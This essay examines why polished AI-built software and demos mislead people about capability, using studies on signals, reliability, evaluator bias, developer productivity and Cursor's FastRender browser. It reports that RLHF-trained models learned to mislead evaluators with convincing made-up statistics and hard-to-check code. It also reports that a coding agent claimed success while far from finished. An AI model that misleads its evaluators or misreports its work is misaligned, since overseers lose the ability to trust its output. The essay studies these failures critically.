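# Why polished AI-built prototypes mislead judgments of real capability

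## What a demonstration shows and what it leaves untested

AI systems that write software can turn a few sentences into a working website, game or phone app within minutes, and into something much larger within days. People usually see the result in a demonstration, or demo, in which the presenter chooses the inputs. A viewer watches a tidy page respond correctly to every click and infers that the software is sound. Many viewers then also infer that the AI system that built it can do the job. Both inferences rest on polish, meaning the qualities a viewer can notice in a short look: layout, fluent text, tidy structure and a main path that works.

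People who will depend on software need it to be production-grade, meaning good enough to rely on over time, including on unusual inputs, under attack and after changes. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, said in a June 2025 talk that a demo is "works.any()" and a product is "works.all()", according to a write-up in the newsletter Latent Space. In code, the first is true if at least one case works, and the second only if every case does.

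### Beyond the main path

In a demo of an imagined booking site for a small theatre, the presenter picks a date, chooses two seats, pays with a test card and receives a confirmation. This doesn't test edge cases, which are unusual but legitimate inputs or situations outside the main path, such as two customers buying the last seat in the same second. It doesn't test security either, because an attacker does things no presenter would do, like changing the booking number in the address bar to read a stranger's details. The demo also leaves load untested. A search that reads every record feels instant with twenty bookings but may stall with two million. Nor does the demo show how hard the next change will be. If the code repeats the pricing rule in nine places, the theatre will find out when someone adds a student discount and misses one.

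In *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome*, Sam Saffron, who maintains Discourse, a large open-source forum project, likens an AI-made prototype to a "movie set". The prototype makes an idea tangible and reveals problems that a written plan would miss, but nobody vouches for its code, and making it fit for production may take days of engineering.

Much of this software comes from agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a terminal. In *Agentic Engineering Patterns*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) says the defining feature of coding agents is that they can run the code they write, so they can test and correct it without a person's guidance at each turn. Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI and accepting the code largely unread.

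Automated tests are small programs that run the software on set inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. An AI agent often writes its own tests, so if it misreads the task, both the code and the tests can contain the same mistake. Hidden tests, which the agent cannot see while it works, guard against this and against code written to fit the tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing different systems on the same work. The presenter cannot choose the inputs, but the benchmark still covers only what its makers thought to check.

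### Why polish used to be better evidence

Judging a prototype by its appearance was reasonable when a neat interface and clear documentation took time and skill, because people who had both had usually taken care over the rest. Under Bayes' rule, the strength of such a clue depends on how often it appears when a claim is true compared with how often it appears when the claim is false.

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose half of all products are sound, 90% of the sound ones look polished, and 20% of the unsound ones do. Then:

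P(sound | polished) = (0.90 × 0.50) / (0.90 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.50) ≈ 0.82

Suppose half of 200 products are sound, and 90 of the sound ones and 20 of the unsound ones look polished. A polished product is then sound 82% of the time. If AI makes polish so easy to produce that 85 of the unsound products have it, that figure falls to 51%, barely above the 50% chance for a product picked at random. Among products that look rough, the share that are sound rises from 11% to 40%.

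| Unsound products that look polished | Chance that a polished product is sound | Chance that a rough-looking product is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 11% |
| 85% | 51% | 40% |

AI-built software can still be good. If better models raised the share of sound products from 50% to 80%, a polished product would be sound 81% of the time, even though polish is easy to produce. But its polish would add only about one percentage point to that confidence, and the rest would come from knowing the models' record.

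*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that a similar signal lost its value on Freelancer.com, an online market for short jobs, after large language models arrived. The signal was the worker's written proposal, so the parallel with software is loose, but the study covers coding jobs and records whether the hired worker finished. It scored proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely they engaged with the job on offer. Before large language models, a proposal one standard deviation better helped a worker's chances as much as a bid about $26 lower. Employers had reason to pay more for better proposals because they reflected more effort, and effort predicted successful completion. Afterwards, the average score rose from 5.2 to 7.5, the same improvement in a proposal was worth only about $15, and the score no longer predicted whether hired workers completed the job.

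Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform around April 2023, when it gave some workers a one-click proposal writer. Workers who had tailored their letters least gained most from it, which narrowed the visible difference between applicants. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and employers turned to workers' past ratings instead. How much harm followed is less clear. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals carry no information, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. But Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion in the months after the launch, though they call this result preliminary. Employers on a busy platform get constant practice at judging applicants, and people elsewhere may adjust more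 slowly. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that readers still form overly positive impressions of others from their writing, despite the wide use of AI.

A hundred recorded changes, a good introductory document and automated tests used to be a fair sign that a public software project had been made with care. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) reports being able to produce all of that in half an hour. The result looks identical to a carefully made project and may or may not be as good, and Willison writes, "Even for my own projects, I can't tell." Willison now looks for evidence of use, and gives more weight to a vibe-coded tool that its maker has relied on every day for two weeks than to an immaculately documented one that nobody has run.

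### What one good run can hide

The calculations so far concern the product. The second step is to infer from the product what the system that made it can do, which raises three more problems: the length of the task, the choice of what to show, and the number of runs.

A demo is short and most real work is long. If every step of a task succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure ruins the whole, then t steps succeed with probability p^t. At 99% per step, ten steps come off 90% of the time and 200 steps only 13% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to get the length of task at which success drops to a chosen level s:

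H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If every step must succeed and errors are independent, a system that is 99% accurate per step has even odds of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, the task can be about 693 steps, or ten times as long. Someone watching short demos would be unlikely to notice this difference in accuracy.

Real models break both assumptions. In an experiment where models had to answer without intermediate reasoning, Sinha and colleagues gave them a list of words with a number attached to each and asked them to keep a running total as words came in. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but within 15 turns even the best open model tested, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models became more likely to make new errors when they could see their earlier ones. Models that reason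 before answering did not show this effect, and one, GPT-5, could execute more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Agents that test their work can also repair a failed step, which the formula rules out. The 13% is therefore a poor forecast for any particular agent, but it shows why success on ten steps is weak evidence about 200.

A demonstration can mislead simply because the presenter chose which attempt to show. Suppose a system succeeds one time in five. A presenter who tries ten times has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of getting at least one good take to show. The chance that all ten attempts would work is about one in ten million. The presenter need not be dishonest, since people naturally share the attempt that came out well, but a viewer who does not know how many attempts there were cannot correct for the selection.

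Researchers use two measures to separate what an agent can do from what it does reliably. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the two. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks, one covering general assistant work and the other simulated customer service. They turned off the models' adjustable randomness where they could. Agents that could solve a task still often failed it on another run, and many also had trouble when the researchers only reworded the instructions. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on the customer service tasks and barely at all on the others, while accuracy rose faster. Neither benchmark involves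 building software and each agent ran in a single set-up, so the size of the gap may be different for coding agents.

A short series of flawless runs is weak evidence of reliability, even if no failed runs were left out. A system with failure rate f gets through five runs without a fault with probability (1 − f)^5, which is still about 5% when f is 45%. Five flawless runs therefore rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 45%. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 flawless runs in a row, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299. These figures hold only if the inputs are a random sample of what users will do, and in a demo the presenter chooses the inputs.

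### Karpathy on the distance from demo to product

Andrej Karpathy's view of demos comes from self-driving cars. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*), he recalled riding in an early Waymo car around Palo Alto in about 2014. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close. Eleven years later he did not consider the job done, and he pointed out that the first self-driving demos date from the 1980s.

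Karpathy explains this as a "march of nines". Something that works 90% of the time, which is enough for a demo, has one nine of reliability, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Each nine takes about as much work as the one before, although it removes fewer failures. By his rough count, the team at Tesla got through two or three in five years. The gap between demo and product is widest where failure does serious harm. Karpathy includes production-grade code here, since one mistake can leak the personal data of millions of people, but not most vibe coding. "I'm very unimpressed by demos," he told Patel. He gives a little more credit to a demo that the viewer can operate, but even that is no substitute for a product in real use.

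Patel argued that self-driving teams spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which language models now supply from the start, and that copying software costs far less than building cars. Karpathy agreed about the cost and expected faster adoption for that reason, but he doubted the first point because the models still had many gaps. The reliability a job requires also depends on whether a person checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its output, but unacceptable working alone.

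### Two ways to misjudge

Overrating from polish means assuming that work is sound because it looks finished. It produces false positives, in which a person or an automated grader accepts faulty work as correct. Underrating from visible flaws is the opposite error of dismissing a real ability because the demonstration had an obvious flaw.

People misjudged software by its appearance before AI. In *The Iceberg Secret, Revealed* (Joel on Software, 2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky estimates that the user interface is about 10% of the work on a typical program, and warns that people who do not program judge the other 90% by it. If they see a beautiful screen, they think the program is almost done. Spolsky had also seen the opposite happen when he showed a client's executives a web project that was fully functional but still lacked its graphic design. They spent the entire meeting complaining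 about how it looked, which took about a day to fix.

A polished look can also discourage questions that would expose a problem. The designer Bill Buxton argued in a 2007 book that people criticise something less when it looks polished. In *Your AI Prototype Looks Too Good*, diegoux applies this to AI-made prototypes and suggests that teams deliberately make early versions look rough. Spolsky gave much the same advice in 2002.

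Underrating has become easier for two reasons. First, a rough surface is weaker evidence of bad work than it was. The last column of the table shows that a rough-looking product once had an 11% chance of being sound and now has a 40% chance. Second, judgments go out of date quickly. By the compounding formula, a system that is 99% accurate per step fails a 200-step task 87 times in 100, while a successor at 99.9% fails it 18 times in 100. A viewer who judged the successor by the first system's failure would badly underrate it.

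In the October 2025 interview, Karpathy called coding agents extremely impressive and said he used them daily, but that as stand-ins for an employee "they just don't work". Within about three months, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, he had concluded that they crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" that December. Willison (2026), in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, dates the change to November, when new models went from writing code that mostly worked, under close watch, to code that almost always did what he had asked. Neither man was reporting a controlled test, and an expert who steers an agent all day still makes up for some of its unreliability. But both used agents on their own projects, which is better evidence than a demo. In an April 2026 talk quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's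 Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy said "you really had to look again" to people who had formed their opinion of AI on the previous year's chatbots.

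## Experiments on people and models judging AI work

Researchers studied how a product's look affects people's opinion of it long before AI could write software. In *Apparent Usability vs. Inherent Usability* (1995), Kurosu and Kashimura, at Hitachi's design centre in Tokyo, asked 26 people, most of them designers and engineers, to arrange the same keys and displays on a cash machine's screen. They then had 252 students rate each layout from one to ten for beauty and for how easy it looked to use. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.589, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

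Interface designers had also named seven features that they thought made a cash machine easier to operate, such as grouping the keys by function and keeping the cancel key away from the numbers. Six of the seven had little relation to how easy the students thought a layout looked. The exception was a number pad arranged like a telephone's, which the students could recognise at a glance. Its correlation with apparent ease was 0.730, higher than beauty's. None of the students operated a machine, and a correlation cannot show whether beauty made a layout look easy or looking easy made it seem beautiful.

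Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar (2000), in *What is beautiful is usable*, had people use the machine before the final rating. Each of 132 engineering students rated nine of the layouts, then used one that he or she had rated as attractive, middling or ugly. For about half the students, the researchers added delays averaging nine seconds per task and buttons that failed on the first press, which raised the average time per task from 23.5 to 37.5 seconds. The machine's looks had a statistically significant effect on how usable the students said it was, but these faults did not. The correlation between perceived beauty and perceived usability was 0.66 before use and 0.71 afterwards. Each student had only one short session, and a single question measured usability.

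Later experiments did not find the same effect. In *Is beautiful really usable?*, Tuch, Roth and colleagues (2012) had 80 people look for items in one of four versions of an online shop that differed in looks and ease of use. Looks did not affect how usable people found the shop, but people who had struggled with a badly organised version rated its appearance lower. In *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability*, Grishin and Gillan (2019) built four versions of a website where patients could see test results and book appointments, and 117 people each used one version on four occasions. Their usability ratings also depended on the site's actual usability, not its looks.

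The studies may disagree because their faults differed in severity. Students using Tractinsky's slow cash machine still finished their tasks, but people using the worse versions of the patient website completed less than a third as many tasks as people using the better ones. A fault that stops someone from finishing a task is hard to overlook, even on a good-looking page. Grishin and Gillan also found that usability ratings rose over the four occasions as people got faster, although they did not complete more tasks correctly.

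The assumption that attractive software works better is also partly true. The University of Wuppertal's *Aesthetics as a performance booster* (2026) describes an analysis of 31 studies with 18,794 participants, in which attractive design had a small to medium positive effect on performance, such as speed and accuracy. The results varied considerably between studies, and the team included only studies whose participants noticed the difference in looks.

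### Training on human approval

These experiments all concern ease of use, which people can experience for themselves. But a judge who spends only a few minutes on a wrong answer or a faulty program may see no sign of the error. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a standard way of training AI models makes such errors harder to find.

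The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a sample of a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, because asking a person about every output would cost too much. They then adjust the first model so that its outputs get higher scores from the reward model. Developers hope that correctness will rise with the score. But if people tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, the reward model learns to score it highly, and training makes the first model produce more of it. This can happen without anyone intending it; Wen and colleagues used ordinary training, with no instruction to deceive.

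The study used two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model received a question about a long passage and two possible answers, picked one and argued for it. Thirty-five freelancers, all native English speakers, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the passage. In the second, a model wrote a short Python program to solve a programming puzzle. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could test it with inputs they wrote themselves. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the puzzle's tests, of which there were 34 on average.

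For the question-answering task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on judgments people had made, without a time limit, of arguments on the same task. The other was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two AI models. For the programming task, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in its set.

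The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version they saw. Approval rose in all three set-ups, but correctness hardly changed.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
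| Questions, judgments on the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. A change in which questions the model could answer therefore does not explain the rise. A lack of effort does not explain it either, because evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. In one of the question-answering set-ups, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

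The trained model's programs were harder to check. They had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that let a reader follow a program one step at a time. Evaluators who could not follow the code had to rely on their own tests. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards wrong programs could pass all three to five. On one puzzle, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but it failed the evaluator's first test and its error was easy to locate. Training also reduced the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

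The evaluators here approved code whose main path worked when they tried it, even though the code had become less tidy. In the question-answering task, the change was closer to polish in the usual sense. Both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained one invented it more convincingly and contradicted itself less. It supported one wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

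### How far the result reaches

One objection to the programming half of the experiment is that the researchers trained the model by rewarding it for passing two easy tests, not for winning human approval, and it became good at passing easy tests. However, this reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63), and the model never saw the tests that the evaluators wrote. Still, only ten people judged the programs, and the rise in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

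In the question-answering half, the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than anyone can read closely in three minutes. Evaluators were wrong about 40% of the time even before the training, so their judgment had little room to get worse. The passages may also have been too long for the model, a version of Llama 2. Its standard limit is 4,096 tokens, so unless the researchers extended it, the model could not process a whole passage of average length. If the model could not process the evidence, it had little chance of becoming more accurate, and persuading evaluators was the easier way to a higher reward.

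Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the evaluators' skill and asked them only to judge answers right or wrong. For comparison, they also rewarded models for being correct. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from rewarding something that only resembled correctness, and a developer with a good automatic check for correctness can avoid much of it.

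The percentages show that approval from people in a hurry can rise while the work gets no better. They do not show that a capable model's polished work is usually wrong, and they are not estimates for the models of 2026. Both models had about seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, and were small even in 2024. The models of 2026 are far more capable, and developers also train them in other ways.

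*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested the human judgments that go into such training. Fifty people chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer labelled as the chosen one. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". The page did not show the two answers side by side, and people may pay more attention when they have something at stake. Still, many of these preferences were so weak that people could defend the opposite one a moment later.

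### Public votes and style control

Arena, known as Chatbot Arena and then LMArena until January 2026, publishes a well-known ranking of AI models. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Rankings of AI-generated web apps use the same kind of vote.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined nearly 50,000 of the site's votes. Winning answers averaged 192 words, compared with 160 for losing ones, and were more likely to contain bold text, lists and exclamation marks. This does not prove that voters reward length itself, since longer answers may contain more information.

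To turn votes into a ranking, the site gives each model a strength and finds the set of strengths that best fits all the votes. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal strengths give each model a 50% chance. Under this formula, a model that wins votes by writing longer answers gets the same credit as one that wins by being right. The site's "style control" adds a term for the difference in style between the two answers:

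P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + s))

Here s is a weighted sum of differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. A regression, a statistical method for separating several influences on one outcome, estimates the weights and the strengths together. It can separate them because the same model writes longer answers than its opponent on some questions and shorter ones on others. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer, the regression attributes that part of its success to length. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths, as though every pair of answers had the same length and formatting.

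Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, which corresponds to a total of about 0.41 in the exponent. If A usually writes longer answers and the regression attributes 0.25 of that to style, a difference in strength of about 0.16 remains. With style held equal, A would win about 54% of the time, so more than half of its apparent lead came from presentation. (These numbers are invented.)

When the site's operators introduced style control in August 2024, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. At least on this measure, voters had underrated the two models that rose because other models presented their answers more attractively.

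The adjustment can also overcorrect. If an answer is longer because it includes a necessary warning, the regression may count some of the warning's value as style. It also corrects only for the features it measures, which do not include a confident tone or flattery. Above all, it does not check whether an answer is right, so a voter who cannot spot a faulty program will approve it regardless of the answer's length.

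### AI models as judges

Developers often use an AI model as the judge because it costs less than paying people and can grade thousands of answers in an hour. Researchers can also test an AI judge's preference for style more strictly than a person's. Zhang and colleagues took answers that contained a feature such as bold text and removed only that feature. They made 200 pairs of original and edited answers for each feature and asked several AI judges which version was better. A judge that assessed only content would choose each version about half the time.

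GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 86.75% and the one with a list 75.75%. In records of earlier judgments, human voters also preferred bold text and lists, though less strongly, but did not share the model's preference for emojis and links. Zhang and colleagues also found cases in which bold formatting led GPT-4 to choose the answer with worse content.

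Other judges had different preferences. One reward model, which scored several aspects of quality separately, was almost neutral about lists (50.5%) but chose bold text 98% of the time. Another, trained on data meant to remove several biases, still preferred lists 84% of the time. Very little biased data is needed to create such a preference. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on a set in which 0.7% of the examples favoured an answer only because it had a list, its preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. They then used reward models like this to train a chatbot, which used bold text and lists even more than before.

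These judges date from 2024, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones. In 2026, Wu tested fifteen more recent models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a different weakness. Each model chose between two answers and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. Models changed their answers much more often under open pressure. Across the thirteen models for which the comparison was clean, the median model did so 91.4% of the time.

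Some models seemed to resist the false statement only because they could still read their own reasons. When Wu had the models state a choice without giving reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still detected nearly every false statement. The experiment shows that the wording of a follow-up question can reverse a judge's verdict, but it does not measure a preference for style.

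In another experiment, Wu trained small reward models on human preferences after swapping the winner and loser in some of the pairs. Swapping half the pairs left the models no information about quality to learn from, so they gave longer answers higher scores, and the correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

Anyone who relies on an AI judge can repeat Zhang and colleagues' test by removing the bold text and checking whether the verdict changes. If it does, the verdict depended at least partly on the formatting.

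### Developers judging their own speed

People who work with AI tools for weeks have far more evidence than someone who votes after a minute's reading, so one might expect their opinions to be more accurate. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested this with experienced programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers completed 246 real tasks on public software projects between February and June 2025. The developers had an average of five years' experience on their projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code.

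The developers listed the tasks in advance and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on that task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. The measure was the change in average completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

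A value of −0.20 would mean that tasks took 20% less time with AI. The researchers also adjusted for task difficulty, using the developers' own forecasts.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

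The developers misjudged the effect of AI even though the task times came from their own records. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real times, with or without AI, so they could generally tell which tasks would be long, but they were wrong about whether AI would shorten them.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' optimism, the AI's unreliability, the size of the projects and the developers' familiarity with the code, which left less for the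 AI to help with. The trial was too small to say how much each cause contributed. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel faster, though the trial did not establish this.

The researchers warned at the time against applying the result to all programming and thought AI might well save time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. They had also seen early signs that agents could often write the core of a change correctly but leave out tests or documentation. METR later examined this shortfall by asking maintainers to review such work.

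### What changed after early 2025

The 19% slowdown applies to early-2025 tools, and METR no longer treats it as current. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, suggest a speedup.

| Developers | Tools | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
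| 16 in the first trial | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them, in the second trial | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so the figures alone do not establish a speedup. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the developers and tasks that would gain most from AI were missing from the trial. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

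Withholding even one task can hide a large saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without. All ten take 20 hours with AI and 38 without, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial finds no saving. The real bias was probably smaller, since METR estimates that the problem affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

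The second trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may also have discouraged people from taking part, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. But METR concluded from its conversations with participants that AI was probably saving developers more time in early 2026 than a year before. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) goes further, saying the new data suggest a material speedup from recent models. Someone who cites the old 19% as evidence that today's coding tools slow experts down is now underrating those tools.

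It is still hard to say how large the benefit has become, because the newest figures are again people's own estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on how the question was asked. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some work so quick that people do things they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher may build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week, but the project may not gain much from it.

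METR doubts that all of these gains are real. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They may have learned to correct for overconfidence, or they may have overcorrected. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain.

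## The web browser built by Cursor's agents

In January 2026, Cursor, whose code editor most developers in METR's first trial used, announced that AI agents using an OpenAI model had built a web browser. "We built a browser with GPT-5.2 in Cursor," its chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X. He said that the agents had run uninterrupted for a week and written more than three million lines of code, and that the browser "kind of works". The post had over six million views by 23 January (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

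Wilson Lin, the engineer who ran the project, gave a more cautious account on Cursor's website. Lin wrote in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents had run for close to a week and produced over a million lines of code, and linked to the project's public repository, FastRender, which holds the code and a history of every change. The article never stated that the browser worked, but it included a video of web pages and the remark that "building a browser from scratch is extremely difficult", and some readers took the project for a success. The headline of The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems* ended with "delivers a working browser".

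More details came out over the next two weeks, many of them in Willison's (2026) interview with Lin, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*.

| | Truell's post | Lin's article | Later in January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | More than 3 million | More than 1 million | About 1.6 million (Willison) |
| Time | One week | Close to a week | About a week for the longest run, three weeks for the research project (Lin) |
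| Agents at once | Not given | Hundreds | About 2,000 at the peak (Lin) |
| JavaScript | A custom engine | Not mentioned | Switched off (Lin) |

Nobody explained why the line counts differed by a factor of three. The repository was still growing, and the count also depends on whether it includes tests, comments and copies of other people's libraries.

Even an exact count would reveal little about the browser, because lines of code measure how much text a program contains, not what it can do. A booking site that repeats its pricing rule in nine places has more code than one that contains the rule once, but it is a worse program. Good changes can also remove code. In another experiment that Lin described, agents rewrote part of Cursor's own editor to use a different software framework, adding 266,000 lines and deleting 193,000. The code grew by only 73,000 lines despite 459,000 lines of edits,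 and neither number shows whether the editor still worked. The new version passed Cursor's automated checks, which was more informative, although Lin added that it still needed careful review.

### How the agents divided the work

Lin began with a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5. It wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of the larger task and often reported success when it was far from finished. Lin then tried many agents of equal rank, which used a shared file to choose tasks. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents could not claim the same task. Agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and twenty of them did about as much work as two or three. They also avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes, since no agent was responsible for the whole.

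The next design gave the agents different roles. Planners studied the code and wrote tasks, and could start other planners for specific areas, such as page styling. Each worker completed one task without seeing the larger plan. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue.

Lin's longer follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, described a final design without the judge. Each worker changed its own copy of the code, then sent the planner a note on what it had done and any potential problems. Lin's team also dropped the "integrator", an agent that checked quality and combined the workers' changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

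The team also gave up some correctness for speed. When it required every commit (a recorded change to the code) to be free of errors, one typing mistake could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. So the team let agents submit code with small errors and relied on other agents to repair them soon after. Lin concluded in a follow-up that such a system needs a final clean-up before each release.

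### What a browser has to do

A web page arrives as text, which the browser engine turns into the page on the screen. The engine first reads the HTML, which describes the content, and builds a tree of headings, paragraphs, links and images. Many real pages contain mistakes, which the engine has to interpret as other browsers do. It then reads the CSS, which describes the page's appearance, and works out which rule applies where several conflict. Next, it calculates the size and position of every box and line of text, a step called layout. It also has to choose the right letter forms, which in Arabic depend on the neighbouring letters. This step is called shaping. Finally, the engine paints the result on the screen.

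Most modern sites also include JavaScript programs, which can change the tree at any moment, for example when someone opens a menu. The engine must then redo much of the work quickly enough that the change feels instant. It must also keep sites apart, so that a malicious page cannot read a bank statement open in another tab.

A screenshot of a page tests only the features that the page uses, and it cannot test menus, forms, speed or security. Lin told Willison that during the earlier work, FastRender's agents took screenshots of their own output and compared them with reference images. Agents can keep adjusting the code until those pages look right, so a demo that uses the same pages is weak evidence of how well the browser displays others.

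### Whether it compiled and ran

FastRender is written in Rust, so a compiler must translate its code into a working program before it can run, and the compiler stops if it finds certain errors. On 16 January, two days after Lin's article, the pseudonymous developer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that trying to compile the browser had produced 34 errors. The developer then tried the previous 100 commits and wrote, "I couldn't find a single commit that compiled cleanly." Someone had already reported the same problem as issue 98 in the repository. The project's automated checks were also failing, and the repository had no instructions for building the browser.

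embedding-shapes did not expect a rival to Chrome, but argued that anything presented as a browser should at least compile and display a trivial page. The published code failed that test. embedding-shapes also suspected that it had never compiled, which the evidence does not establish. At the peak rate in Lin's follow-up, about 1,000 commits an hour, 100 commits is six minutes' work. The usual rate must have been much lower, since the repository had fewer than 30,000 commits in total, but the sample still probably covers hours and not weeks.

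The team's tolerance for small errors may explain why all 100 failed. Lin told Willison that agents usually fixed an error within a few commits, so that the number of errors stayed stable. But if new errors keep arriving, the code can be broken almost all the time even though no single error lasts long. If errors arise independently, at an average of r per commit, and each survives for L commits, then:

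P(no errors at a given moment) = e^−(r × L)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that every second commit introduces an error and each error lasts ten commits. The code then contains five errors on average, and someone who downloads it at a random moment has only about a 0.7% chance of getting a version without errors. This is why the clean-up before a release matters.

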